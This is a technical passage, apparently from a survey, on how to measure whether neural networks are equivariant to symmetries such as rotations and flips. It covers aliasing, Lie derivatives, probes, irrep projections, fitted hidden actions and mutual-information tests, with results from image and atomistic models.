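Most image networks also shrink their channels on the way to the output, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each block. With blocks of two, the row (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) becomes (2, 4), and the 5 is left over. The flipped row (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) becomes (5, 3) instead of (4, 2), so the layer isn't equivariant to flips. With six values nothing is left over, and it is. Edixhoven and colleagues prove the general condition for quarter turns and flips:

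(i − k) mod s = 0,

where i is the width of the input, k the width of the window and s the stride, the distance from one window to the next.

Changing the image size by one pixel can change whether the condition holds. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a small network to tell an image from a copy turned by 90 degrees, which is impossible for a network that is invariant to quarter turns. The network had a single group convolution with kernel size 3 and stride 2, followed by pooling over positions and orientations. It learned to separate the two copies perfectly on a 32×32 image but could not on a 33×33 image, because the stride divides 33 − 3 but not 32 − 3.

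Nobody would normally train a network to do this, but equivariance also weakened in ordinary training. When the researchers trained a larger group-convolutional network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the equivariance error in the last stage rose above its level at random initialisation. They report a similar effect on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images whose orientation is arbitrary.

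To measure the consequences, they chose input sizes that made the same architecture either exactly or approximately equivariant. They then tested the trained networks on upright images and on images in all four orientations.

| Data set | Network | Accuracy in the original orientation | Average accuracy over four orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ordinary convolutions | 93.2% | 52.7% |
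| | approximately equivariant | 94.8% | 79.2% |
| | exactly equivariant | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| ImageNet | ordinary convolutions | 70.0% | 48.1% |
| | approximately equivariant | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| | exactly equivariant | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| PatchCamelyon | ordinary convolutions | 85.4% | 82.4% |
| | approximately equivariant | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| | exactly equivariant | 87.4% | 87.4% |

The exact networks have the same accuracy in both columns, as the proof requires. The approximate ones lose 12 to 16 points on photographs, which a test on upright images alone would not reveal. On CIFAR-10, the approximate network is slightly more accurate than the exact one on upright images, probably because orientation is a useful clue when all the photographs are upright. The loss is small on PatchCamelyon, where the training data already contain every orientation.

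### Aliasing

Choosing the right input size does not help with rotations by 10 degrees or shifts by half a pixel, where the main problem is *aliasing*. Aliasing occurs when a grid is too coarse to record fine detail, so the detail appears as a false, coarser pattern.

Suppose a wave completes six cycles across an image, and a layer samples it at eight evenly spaced points. The samples of cos(2π·6x) are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, the same as those of a wave with two cycles. If the image moves right by 1/24 of its width, the samples become 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1. This is the old pattern moved left by one sample, or 1/8 of the width, whereas an equivariant layer would have moved it right by 1/24 of the width.

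A wave with n cycles sampled at f points appears to have n mod f cycles if that number is below f/2, and (n mod f) − f if it is above. Here 6 becomes −2, where the minus sign means the motion is reversed.

Activation functions can cause aliasing even when the grid stays the same size. Squaring a wave with three cycles produces one with six, too many for eight samples to represent. ReLU has a similar effect because it creates sharp corners in a smooth wave, which add high frequencies.

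The same problem affects networks for data on a sphere. In *Spin Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (2026), the convolutions are exactly equivariant to rotations, and only the activations and normalisation introduce errors. *SO(3)-RoPE for Spherical Transformers* (2026) describes a model whose attention is equivariant to every rotation. However, the model's first layer uses a grid based on the icosahedron, so the whole model is exactly equivariant only to the icosahedron's 60 rotational symmetries.

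A finer grid reduces the error but uses more memory. *Equivariant Spherical Transformer for Efficient Molecular Modeling* (2025) reports that going from 128 to 512 sample points raised peak memory from about 2.5 to 12.4 gigabytes and hardly changed the accuracy.

Aliasing may also explain why two versions of EquiformerV2, a model designed to be equivariant to rotations, scored only 0.05 and 0.02 for rotations in Hänseroth and Dreßler's tests. The model's activation function samples features on a spherical grid. In *EquiformerV3*, Liao, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) replaced that function with one designed to stay strictly equivariant on a simpler grid. Limited numerical precision could also contribute to the low scores.

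### The Lie derivative

To find out which layers cause such errors, Gruver and colleagues use the *Lie derivative*, the rate at which equivariance fails under an infinitesimal transformation. Let g_t be a shift by t pixels or a rotation by t radians. Transform the input by g_t, run the network, and undo the transformation on the output. If the network is equivariant, the result doesn't depend on t. The Lie derivative is its rate of change at t = 0:

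Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ(g_t)⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0.

An invariant output doesn't transform with the input, so there is no output transformation to undo. For the earlier classifier, whose probability of "cat" is 0.5 + 0.5 sin θ at angle θ, the Lie derivative is 0.5 cos θ per radian. This is zero at 90 degrees even though the classifier is not invariant, so a zero derivative at a single input can't establish the symmetry. Gruver and colleagues average the squared size of the derivative over many images and divide by the number of outputs.

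The chain rule splits this error by layer. For a layer h followed by a layer f,

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df·(Lh)(x),

where df is the matrix of derivatives of f at h(x). Each layer contributes its own error, which later layers then enlarge or shrink. If h has an error of 0.2 and f shrinks small differences to a quarter, h contributes 0.05. If f adds an error of 0.1 itself, the total lies between 0.05 and 0.15, because the two parts can cancel or reinforce each other. The split also presupposes a hidden action for the values between the layers, such as shifting a channel when the image shifts.

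Gruver and colleagues applied the split to 100 ImageNet images. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from subsampling and activation functions. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and relate these through attention. In these models, the largest share of the error came from the first step, which turns patches into lists of numbers. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotation and rescaling as for shifts. This fits the view that aliasing is the common cause.

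They then compared 410 trained classifiers. More accurate models were more equivariant to shifts, and convolutional networks and vision transformers of equal accuracy did not differ significantly. Many transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks, even though only convolutional networks have shift equivariance built into their layers. Adding a blur before subsampling, an architectural remedy for aliasing, made ResNet-50 more equivariant, but larger models, more data and better training methods often had a larger effect.

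Gruver and colleagues also took a vision transformer that had learned to fill in hidden parts of images and trained it further on rotated handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.14% of test digits, while six networks with rotation symmetry built in misclassified between 0.68% and 2.28%. Low error on this task requires approximate rotation invariance, so the transformer had learned most of that invariance. Its earlier training on other images may have helped.

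In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) compared six models and found that the early and middle layers of the four convolutional networks were more equivariant to shifts than those of a vision transformer and a related model without attention. Their method matches single channels before and after the shift, so it would miss an action that mixes channels, as network B's does. It also uses whole-pixel shifts, which hide much of the aliasing. The two results are compatible because a network can have nearly invariant outputs without having equivariant channels.

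### Built-in and learned symmetry at scale

These image experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and their results may not hold for the much larger models trained since. Later studies in physics and chemistry, where the symmetries are exact, examined what happens as models and data grow.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained transformers to predict how solid objects move and collide. A transformer with built-in equivariance to shifts, rotations and reflections had about half the error of a plain one at every training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The plain transformer needed more data, but data augmentation removed this disadvantage when training made thousands of passes over the data. The budgets count idealised operations, and the actual running time for the same count varied by up to a factor of ten.

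*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) reports that the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale in models of molecules. Ten times as much compute reduced the error by about 28% for a plain network and about 60% for eSEN, the best equivariant network. Penalising the plain network for asymmetric predictions did not make its error fall faster with compute.

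However, symmetry alone can't explain the difference, because giving eSEN features with finer angular detail also improved its rate, even though all the versions have rotation equivariance built in.

Hänseroth and Dreßler found a clear split in how exact the symmetry was. Most model families with built-in rotation equivariance scored above 0.98, while three families that had to learn it (PET, ORB and AllScAIP) scored close to 0. But the scale is strict. The score for one structure is

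exp(−(d_E + d_F)),

where d_E is the energy error in thousandths of an electronvolt and d_F the force error in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström. If both are 3, the score is already 0.002. Errors of this size may not matter in use. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) found that the lack of exact equivariance had little effect on bulk properties such as a crystal's vibration spectrum, and notes that averaging predictions over rotations reduces the error further.

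Reaching exact symmetry through data alone is slow. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the error from training on randomly rotated copies falls only as the inverse square root of the number of copies, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, advises against any general rule on whether to build symmetry into the architecture.

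So a network can behave approximately symmetrically without a symmetric design, and such a design is evidence of exact symmetry only if its assumptions hold in the network as it runs. A tester can partly check this easily by giving the network random weights and measuring the symmetry error relative to how much the output normally varies. This works because the guarantee does not depend on the free weights. An error well above rounding error means that some layer breaks the constraint. A small error before training is less conclusive because training can enlarge it, as Edixhoven and colleagues found.

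## What does it show that symmetry information is present in a network?

Researchers look for a symmetry in the activations and weights of an ordinary trained network because its outputs and design do not show how it came to respect that symmetry. They may report finding it when a small classifier can predict from the activations how the input was transformed, when the activations split into parts that transform as particular irreps, or when the weights contain rotated or mirrored copies of the same feature. Any of these satisfies the presence criterion, but each needs its own measurement.

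### Decoding the transformation

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a property of the input from a layer's activations. To look for information about rotation, a researcher can rotate images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train a probe to predict the angle, which guessing would get right 25% of the time.

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) reports such a test on an image network trained to give similar outputs for randomly altered copies of the same photograph, including copies rotated by quarter turns. A probe on the outputs predicted the angle of rotation with 25.6% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. A probe on the layer just before the projection head, a small network at the end of the model, reached 67.6%. The projection head had removed nearly all the information about rotation that this kind of probe could detect.

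The test works because photographs are usually upright, so a sideways tree shows that someone turned the picture. Because tissue samples have no usual orientation, nobody can tell from a single image whether someone turned it. Random pairs of numbers have no usual order either. Network A's hidden values (3, 0) show that the first number was larger, but not whether someone swapped the pair. A probe for the swap would do no better than chance, even though A's hidden values change whenever someone swaps two unequal numbers. So a failed probe does not show that a layer is invariant.

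The result also depends on the probe. Suppose two hidden values p and q are each 1 or −1, and that they are equal if the image is upright and opposite if it is upside down. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of p and q with a threshold, can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. A probe that multiplies p by q is always right.

Researchers disagree about how expressive a probe should be. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some prefer minimal probes, so that success can be attributed to the layer, while others want the most expressive probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information in the layer. Both have a point, but because an expressive probe could also read the rotation from the raw pixels, its success on a hidden layer shows only that the network has not discarded the information. The choice of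 probe does not always change the conclusion. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones on language models, but that accuracy rose and fell across the layers in the same way for both.

A linear probe can succeed at every layer even when the layers arrange the information differently. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, showed pretrained vision transformers striped patterns in 36 orientations. The researchers trained linear probes to read the orientation and also measured whether patterns at similar angles produced similar activations. In most models, this similarity relationship was strongest in the early or middle layers and then weakened, although the probes could read the orientation throughout the networks.

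### Dividing activations among irreps

A probe gives one accuracy for a whole layer, but a finer analysis measures how much of the layer's activity transforms in each possible way. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, by Domina, Abbott and colleagues, uses two such measures, one for outputs and one for hidden values.

The *equivariance error* A is for outputs that should transform by a known action ρ. It undoes the transformation on each output and measures how much the results vary over the orbit:

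A² = ⟨‖f(gx)‖²⟩ − ‖⟨ρ(g)⁻¹f(gx)⟩‖²,

where ⟨ ⟩ is the average over all g in the group. If the output should be invariant, A is simply its standard deviation over the orbit. For example, if a network outputs 3 for one order of two numbers and 4 for the other, A² = 12.5 − 12.25 = 0.25, so A = 0.5. For a continuous function, A is zero exactly when the function is equivariant on that orbit.

Hidden values have no prescribed action, so the second measure, the *character projection*, covers every irrep. For a list of hidden values t and an irrep α of dimension d_α, it is

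B_α = d_α² ⟨‖⟨χ_α(h⁻¹) t(hgx)⟩_h‖²⟩_g,

where the character χ_α(h) is the trace of the matrix that represents h. The inner average extracts the part of t that belongs to α, and the outer average gives the squared size of that part over the orbit. Added up over all irreps, the projections equal the average squared norm of t.

For the swap, the characters are 1 and 1 for the trivial irrep and 1 and −1 for the sign irrep. The projections are therefore the squared norms of the invariant part, which is half the sum of t(x) and t(sx), and the sign-changing part, which is half their difference. For network A at the input (5, 2), these parts are (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), and each has a squared norm of 4.5.

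| Network | Hidden values for (5, 2) and (2, 5) | Average squared norm | Trivial part | Sign part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 9 | 4.5 (50%) | 4.5 (50%) |
| B | (3, 3) and (0, −3) | 13.5 | 2.25 (17%) | 11.25 (83%) |
| C | (5, 2) and (5, 2) | 29 | 29 (100%) | 0 (0%) |

An invertible linear map turns A's hidden values into B's, but A and B have different percentages because the percentages depend on how a network scales and mixes its hidden values. Such a map can't change whether a part is zero, so the zero for C is more informative than the difference between 50% and 83%.

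For irreps with more than one dimension, belonging to the right irrep is also a weaker condition than equivariance. Suppose a model predicts the force on an atom correctly except that it swaps the x and y components. Every component still belongs to the irrep of vectors, but the predicted force does not rotate with the molecule. Testing outputs therefore requires measuring the equivariance error as well.

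### How a model of atoms learned rotations

Domina and colleagues applied both measures to PET, a transformer that predicts the energy of a set of atoms, the forces on them and the stress in the material. Its inputs are the types of the atoms and the vectors between neighbours, so it is invariant to shifts, but it has to learn rotations and reflections from randomly transformed training examples.

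Each irrep of this group has an angular order λ = 0, 1, 2, … and dimension 2λ + 1. Energy is a scalar (λ = 0), forces are vectors (λ = 1), and stress combines λ = 0 and λ = 2. Each order has a proper and a "pseudo" version, which behave alike under rotations but differ in sign under inversion through a point. A pseudoscalar, for instance, stays the same when a molecule rotates but changes sign when the molecule is replaced by its mirror image.

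After 2,000 passes over the training data, the equivariance errors were mostly smaller than the model's total prediction errors. The median ratio of equivariance error to total error was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. This is compatible with PET's near-zero scores on Hänseroth and Dreßler's strict test, which does not compare symmetry errors with the model's other errors.

The character projections show how the symmetry developed. For about the first 20 epochs, all outputs, even the forces, were mostly scalar. Then the scalar part of the forces dropped suddenly and the vector part became dominant, while the higher-order and pseudo parts also rose sharply. At the same time, the non-scalar part of the energy fell almost to zero. The λ = 2 part of the stress appeared only around epoch 200. The equivariance error of the scalar stress rose during training because the untrained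 model's predictions were close to zero and therefore trivially invariant.

The researchers then followed the irreps through the layers. The first layer contained only λ = 0 and λ = 1, because it receives only distances and vectors. The next layer produced higher orders but no pseudo parts, because it processes one pair of atoms at a time and a pseudoscalar requires at least three vectors. Pseudo parts first appeared in the attention layers, which combine several pairs. The features just before the output still contained a considerable share of irreps that the outputs did not need. The final linear step filtered these out, so PET computes a nearly invariant energy from features that are not invariant.

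Scalars already dominated the network before training, so a large scalar share alone is not evidence that a network has learned invariance. The biggest change during training was in how closely each output matched its irrep.

This analysis suggested that PET would have trouble learning targets whose irreps were nearly absent from its layers. Domina and colleagues tested this with a pseudoscalar computed from the geometry of a small molecule. The error barely changed for about 120 epochs, then fell steeply once pseudo parts appeared in the layers. On a harder target, the λ = 8 part of the electron density, PET learned nothing in 2,000 epochs and predicted values near zero.

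The researchers then replaced the plain distances and vectors in the input layer with spherical harmonics, functions of direction that contain higher angular orders from the start. The model still failed to learn the target with orders up to 2, but it succeeded with orders up to 4 or 8. They also recalculated the weights of the final linear step with a penalty on the equivariance error. This reduced the error only modestly for most outputs, but halved it for one component of the stress while reducing accuracy by less than 1%.

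The measurements therefore predicted which targets would be difficult and suggested a remedy. This is good evidence that the early layers limit which symmetries PET can learn. But the remedy was tested by training new networks with a different input layer, so the test does not show which parts of the original network's activations its energy predictions depend on.

### Rotated and mirrored copies of a feature

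Symmetry can also be visible in the weights, as in network A's mirrored neurons. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many families of neurons that detect transformed versions of the same feature in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. One layer has ten neurons that detect curves in different orientations. When a curve is rotated, the neuron that responded most to it responds less and the next one in the family responds more, so a rotation approximately permutes the family. Line detectors repeat after half a turn, because a line looks the same upside down. Other families cover different sizes or colours. Mirrored pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, are common in the middle layers.

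The connections between these neurons have a matching symmetry. If T maps each neuron to its transformed copy, the weight from neuron a to neuron b is approximately the weight from T(a) to T(b). A group convolution imposes this constraint by design. For example, detectors for dog heads facing left and right feed into a detector that responds to both, through weights that are mirror images of each other. Here the copies help explain how the network computes an invariant feature.

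However, the families are often incomplete. Olah and colleagues describe some with "holes", where a copy is missing, and others whose variations don't form a group, such as short and long snouts. They also chose several examples for their clean weights, so the examples don't show how common exact families are.

Bruintjes and colleagues automated the search by applying their channel matching to rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. They rotated an image and paired each channel with the channel whose response to the original image, rotated by the same angle, best matched its own response to the rotated image. In the early and middle layers, channels matched their partners much better than they matched themselves, so the convolutional networks had learned rotated versions of features more than features that are themselves symmetric. Because the method picks each channel's partner separately,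 it doesn't check whether the pairings form a consistent permutation.

Bökman and Kahl looked for a single permutation of a whole layer. They trained a VGG11 network to give the same outputs for an image and its mirror image. Flipping all 128 filters of its second layer and reordering the channels gave nearly the original filters.

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, searched for families spread over several neurons. The method describes each feature by 32 blocks of predicted activations, one for each rotated or reflected version of an image. Features belong to the same family if rearranging their blocks makes them alike. In InceptionV1, the resulting groups largely matched the families that researchers had identified by hand. The blocks also distinguished curves, which repeat after 360 degrees, from lines, which repeat after 180 degrees.

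### Sparse autoencoders for data with symmetries

Gorton's method is a variant of the *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction represents one recognisable feature. Symmetric data cause a problem because the same feature in four orientations may need four dictionary entries.

In Network A, for example, the hidden values for (5, 2) are 3 times the direction (1, 0), and those for (2, 5) are 3 times (0, 1). An ordinary dictionary needs both directions. A different dictionary could contain only (1, 0), together with a matrix that turns it into (0, 1) when the inputs swap places. The coefficient is then 3 for both orders.

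Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, train an autoencoder to give the same coefficients for every transformed version of an input, and separately fit a matrix that predicts how the activations change under the transformation. For a convolutional network trained on images of simple shapes, the fitted matrix explained 99% of the variance in the activations after a quarter turn, compared with 18% when the activations were assumed to stay the same.

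To test whether the method recovers the right features, the researchers generated artificial activations from known directions in 16 dimensions. When there were more features than dimensions, the equivariant autoencoders found the true directions better than ordinary ones did, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The equivariant autoencoders also gave more accurate probes than ordinary ones on networks trained on shapes, galaxies and blood cells. On the galaxies, these probes eventually did as well as probes on the original activations.

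The artificial test favours the equivariant method because the data satisfy the method's assumption. For the real networks, nobody knows the true features, so the evidence is again that a probe can read useful information. Since the training forces the coefficients to be invariant, their invariance doesn't show that the network itself separates what an object is from how it is turned.

### From presence to implementation

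Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that one cannot conclude from any of these findings that the network uses what the researchers found. They point out that neuroscientists faced the same problem. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Similarly, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that language networks can encode linguistic properties their task does not need.

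The distance networks show why a probe can't settle the question. A probe can read which input was larger from A's two neurons, and it works just as well on the same neurons in network C, where they are idle.

Rotated copies are also weak evidence that a network is invariant to rotation. Bruintjes and colleagues trained a small network separately on upright digits, on randomly rotated digits with unchanged labels, and on rotated digits whose labels included the angle. The early and middle layers contained about the same number of rotated copies in all three cases, so the copies did not depend on whether the task was invariant to rotation. In a comparison of large image classifiers, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3 had the most rotated copies before the final layers but the least rotation symmetry at the end. A vision transformer and two EfficientNets showed the opposite pattern, so counting copies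 in the middle layers would have ranked these models in the wrong order for invariance.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probes with interventions in a vision transformer that counts objects. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the activations at image patches containing objects, but replacing these activations with ones from an image with a different count left the prediction unchanged. In the middle layers, where probes recovered the count poorly, the same replacement could change the prediction from 1 to 2. Counting is not a symmetry, but the argument applies to any decoded property.

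### Claims that need presence

Huang and Chang do not reject probing. An intervention can show that a patch affects the predicted count without showing whether the patch carries the count or some intermediate signal. In images with more objects, replacing patches in the middle layers moved the prediction towards the other image's count but often did not reach it. This fits the probing result that those patches carried only imprecise information about the total.

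Some claims are also about the information itself. A network tracks an object's orientation if the orientation can be recovered from its activations. Invariant outputs are not evidence of this, because a network can be invariant as a result of a layer discarding the relevant information, as network C shows. If no possible decoder can recover the orientation from a layer, no later step that depends only on that layer can use it.

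The presence of symmetry information also matters to someone who wants to reuse a network. *Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation* (2023) adds a small module to an ordinary image classifier to estimate how far an image has been rotated, so that the system can rotate it back. The output of the classifier's first stage gave the best angle estimates of any single stage, and combining all stages worked better still. The module needs the angle to be readable from these outputs, whether or not the original classifier used it.

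## How can one tell whether hidden activations transform with the input?

The activation criterion specifies how a layer's activations must change when a transformation g is applied to the input. It requires h(gx) = ρ(g)h(x) for every input x, where h(x) is the layer's activations and ρ is the hidden action. A probe can recover an object's orientation from the layer without showing whether the activations change this way when the object turns.

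The task determines how the output should transform, but not how a hidden layer should. The swap permutes the hidden values of network A and mixes those of network B, and the task of computing a distance gives no reason to prefer either rule. A tester can assume a hidden action, fit one to the activations, or test for a property that any hidden action would imply.

### Assuming a hidden action

The channels of a convolutional layer are small images, so one natural assumption is that they rotate when the input does. Under this assumption, the test is to rotate the channels computed from the original image and compare them with those computed from the rotated image. Gruver and colleagues make an assumption of this kind when they divide the Lie derivative among layers.

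A test that checks only whether activations rotate with the input can miss an exact transformation rule, even for a single filter. The Sobel filter measures how much the brightness increases from left to right. A half turn exchanges left and right, so every increase becomes a decrease, and the filtered image rotates and changes sign. The test compares each value with its negative and gives an error of 200%.

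Bruintjes and colleagues loosen the assumption by allowing each channel to match any rotated channel:

score(c, g) = max over c′ of corr(h(gx)_c, g·h(x)_c′).

The scores are based on correlation rather than the more common cosine similarity because cosine similarity rises with the average activation, which differs between layers. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, scores based on cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the activations, compared with 0.11 for scores based on correlation.

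The looser test still misses actions that mix channels. Such actions are normal in *steerable* networks, where several channels together describe something such as an arrow at each position. If one channel holds the arrow's horizontal component and another holds its vertical component, then after a 45-degree rotation each new component is a combination of both old ones.

*Measuring Learned Equivariance*, by Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, shows how badly a measure can rank networks when it wrongly treats every change in their features as an error. They measured how fast the features of four point-cloud networks change under rotation, relative to the size of the features. A network with exact rotation equivariance got the worst score, 1.00, and an untrained network got the best, 0.25. Ordinary networks scored 0.64 when trained without rotated examples and 0.37 when trained with them.

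A vector that rotates with the input changes at a rate of its own length per radian, which would explain the score of 1.00. The untrained network did well because its features barely respond to the input.

### Fitting a map to the activations

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, estimated the hidden action from data. For each transformation g, they looked for a matrix M_g and a constant b_g such that

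h(gx) ≈ M_g h(x) + b_g

for every image x. They required a simple map because a layer that loses no information always has some map from h(x) to h(gx): reconstruct the image, transform it, and run the layer again.

Even a linear map can have too many weights to fit. Lenc and Vedaldi first tried the method on HOG, a hand-designed set of features that records the directions of edges in each part of an image. The map for a small patch had about a million weights, and an unrestricted fit to 1,000 images predicted new images poorly. The fit worked best when each predicted value depended on only five of the original ones. This version recovered the effect of a half turn exactly, because a half turn only permutes the features.

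They then studied AlexNet, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. The map is an extra layer that moves the value at each position in the channels to its new position, then mixes the channels with small filters. To fit it, they transformed an image, ran AlexNet up to a chosen layer, applied the map to compensate for the transformation, and passed the result to the remaining layers. They adjusted only the map, to minimise the classification error. If the chosen layer transforms in a simple way, the network with the fitted map should classify the transformed image about as well as the original.

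AlexNet misclassifies 43% of untransformed images. The table gives its error on transformed ones.

| Position of the map | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| no map | 44% | 75% | 75% |
| after layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| after layer 2 | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| after layer 3 | 45% | 46% | 47% |
| after layer 4 | 44% | 48% | 49% |
| after layer 5 | 44% | 51% | 53% |

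In AlexNet, a linear map applied to the activations after the first layer can almost completely undo the effect of flipping the input vertically or rotating it by a quarter turn. In deeper layers, such a map recovers less of the accuracy lost to the transformation, but still most of it. Horizontal flips need no compensation because the network is nearly invariant to them.

The fitted maps also show which channels are invariant, because they leave those channels almost unchanged. By this measure, 99.6% of the channels in the fifth layer were approximately invariant to horizontal flips, but only 18% were to vertical flips and 22% to quarter turns.

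However, a map can allow good classification without reproducing the right activations, because it only has to produce activations that the later layers classify correctly. Lenc and Vedaldi also fitted maps for vertical flips directly to the activations. From the third layer on, these maps reproduced the activations more closely than the maps fitted for classification, but led to far more classification errors. The classification results therefore support only the weaker claim that the later layers can use the compensated activations.

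### Maps that do not compose

A collection of good maps, one for each transformation, is not yet a hidden action, because the maps must also compose. For any two transformations g and h, they must satisfy

M_gh = M_g M_h.

For example, the map for a half turn must equal the map for a quarter turn applied twice, and applying the quarter-turn map four times must restore the original activations. If a researcher fits each map separately, the maps may not meet these conditions.

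Suppose a hidden value has mean 0 and the same variance in every orientation of the image. Suppose also that its correlation with its value after the image is turned is 0.8 for a quarter turn and 0.9 for a half turn. The best linear prediction multiplies the value by 0.8 for a quarter turn and 0.9 for a half turn. But applying the quarter-turn map twice multiplies the value by 0.64 rather than 0.9, and applying it four times multiplies it by 0.41, although four quarter turns return the image to its original orientation. This happens because an inexact linear prediction shrinks the value towards the mean, so repeated applications shrink it further.

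Lee (2026), in *Pair-Relative Partial Equivariance for Rotation-Robust Keypoint Descriptor Matching*, gives the general condition. Let C(g) be the average of h(gx)h(x)ᵀ over the data, and let G be the average of h(x)h(x)ᵀ. If G is invertible, the best linear map is M_g = C(g)G⁻¹. Substituting this into the composition rule and multiplying by G on the right gives

C(gh) = C(g)G⁻¹C(h).

In the example, G = 1 if the variance is 1, and the condition fails because 0.9 is not 0.8 × 0.8. An exactly equivariant layer with a linear hidden action always meets the condition, because its best map is ρ(g).

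Lee tested the condition on DeDoDe-B, a network that uses 256 numbers to describe the area around a point in a photograph, so that a program can find the same point in another photograph. Almost all of its training images were upright. The best maps for different angles did not compose. Lee's measure of the discrepancy, which is 0 for maps that compose exactly, was between 0.60 and 0.70.

Requiring the maps to compose made them less accurate. Lee measured the error as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual descriptions. For a half turn, the best separate map had an error of 0.236, while a map from a single group representation had an error of 0.452. For a turn of 30 degrees, the errors were 0.229 and 0.305. Even the best separate maps leave a considerable error, so rotations do not act on these descriptions by any exact linear rule.

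An approximate rule may still be useful. In *Steerers* (2023), Bökman, Edstedt and colleagues fitted a single matrix for a quarter turn and used its powers for the other rotations. Powers of one matrix compose automatically, but four quarter turns make a full turn, so the fourth power must also equal the identity. The fitted matrix meets this condition only approximately.

Bökman and colleagues tested the fitted matrix on pairs of photographs of the same scene, with one photograph turned by a multiple of 90 degrees. The task was to estimate the relative position of the two cameras from matching points. DeDoDe-B alone scored 12 out of 100. Adding the fitted matrix raised the score to 43, close to the 49 for upright pairs. A network can therefore acquire an approximate hidden action for rotations without training on rotated copies. They suggest that this happens because many small details,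 such as edges and corners, occur in every orientation even in upright photographs.

The eigenvalues of the matrix show which irreps the description contains. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to features that a quarter turn leaves unchanged, such as round blobs. The eigenvalue −1 belongs to features that look the same again after a half turn, such as lines. The pair i and −i belongs to features that need a full turn, such as corners.

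When the researchers trained the description and the matrix together, upright and rotated pairs scored almost the same, at 51 and 50. Lee also found that separate maps lost their advantage when DeDoDe-B was trained with them. The failure to compose is therefore a property of this particular trained network, and further training can largely remove it.

### Testing without a hidden action

Schlesinger and colleagues use a test that doesn't require finding the hidden action. Every action can be undone, so if a layer is equivariant, its activations for the original and transformed inputs must determine each other. This can be tested with mutual information.

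Let Y = h(X) and Y′ = h(gX) for a randomly chosen input X. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to specify Y, and H(Y|Y′) is the number still needed by someone who knows Y′. The mutual information is I(Y;Y′) = H(Y) − H(Y|Y′), and its normalised version is

NMI = 2I(Y;Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′)).

The proof that equivariance requires NMI = 1 takes two lines:

1. If h is equivariant, then Y′ = ρ(g)Y and Y = ρ(g)⁻¹Y′, so H(Y′|Y) = H(Y|Y′) = 0.
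2. Hence I(Y;Y′) = H(Y) = H(Y′), and NMI = 1.

A value below 1 therefore rules out every possible hidden action, including those nobody has thought of.

Schlesinger and colleagues tried this on all 65,536 images of 4×4 pixels with values of −1 or 1. They compared the Sobel filter with the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours and treats the four directions alike. To keep the number of different outputs small, they reduced each output pixel to one of two values and added up the pixels in each quarter of the image.

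| Rotation | NMI for the Sobel filter | NMI for the Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.1954 | 1.0000 |
| 180° | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 270° | 0.1954 | 1.0000 |

After a quarter turn of the image, the Sobel filter responds to brightness changes that were originally vertical, which cannot be determined from the original horizontal changes. After a half turn, it responds to the original horizontal changes with the opposite sign. The outputs before and after the half turn therefore determine each other, and the test detects this without the sign change being specified in advance.

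An NMI of 1 is not sufficient for equivariance, partly because a layer scores 1 whenever it gives every input different activations, even if it assigns them at random. The map from an input's activations to those of the transformed input may then be an arbitrary lookup table that no matrix can reproduce.

The test can also miss a failure to compose. Suppose a layer gives these values for two photographs:

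| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Photograph 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

If the data contain only the upright versions, the layer passes for every rotation, because the two photographs have different values at each angle. But no hidden action exists, because a further quarter turn takes the value 2 to 3 for photograph 1 and to 5 for photograph 2. The test detects this conflict when the data include all four orientations. If the data contain every transformed version of every input and NMI is 1 for every g, the rules compose, because applying the rule for gg′ to h(x) and applying the rule for g to h(g′x) both give h(gg′x).

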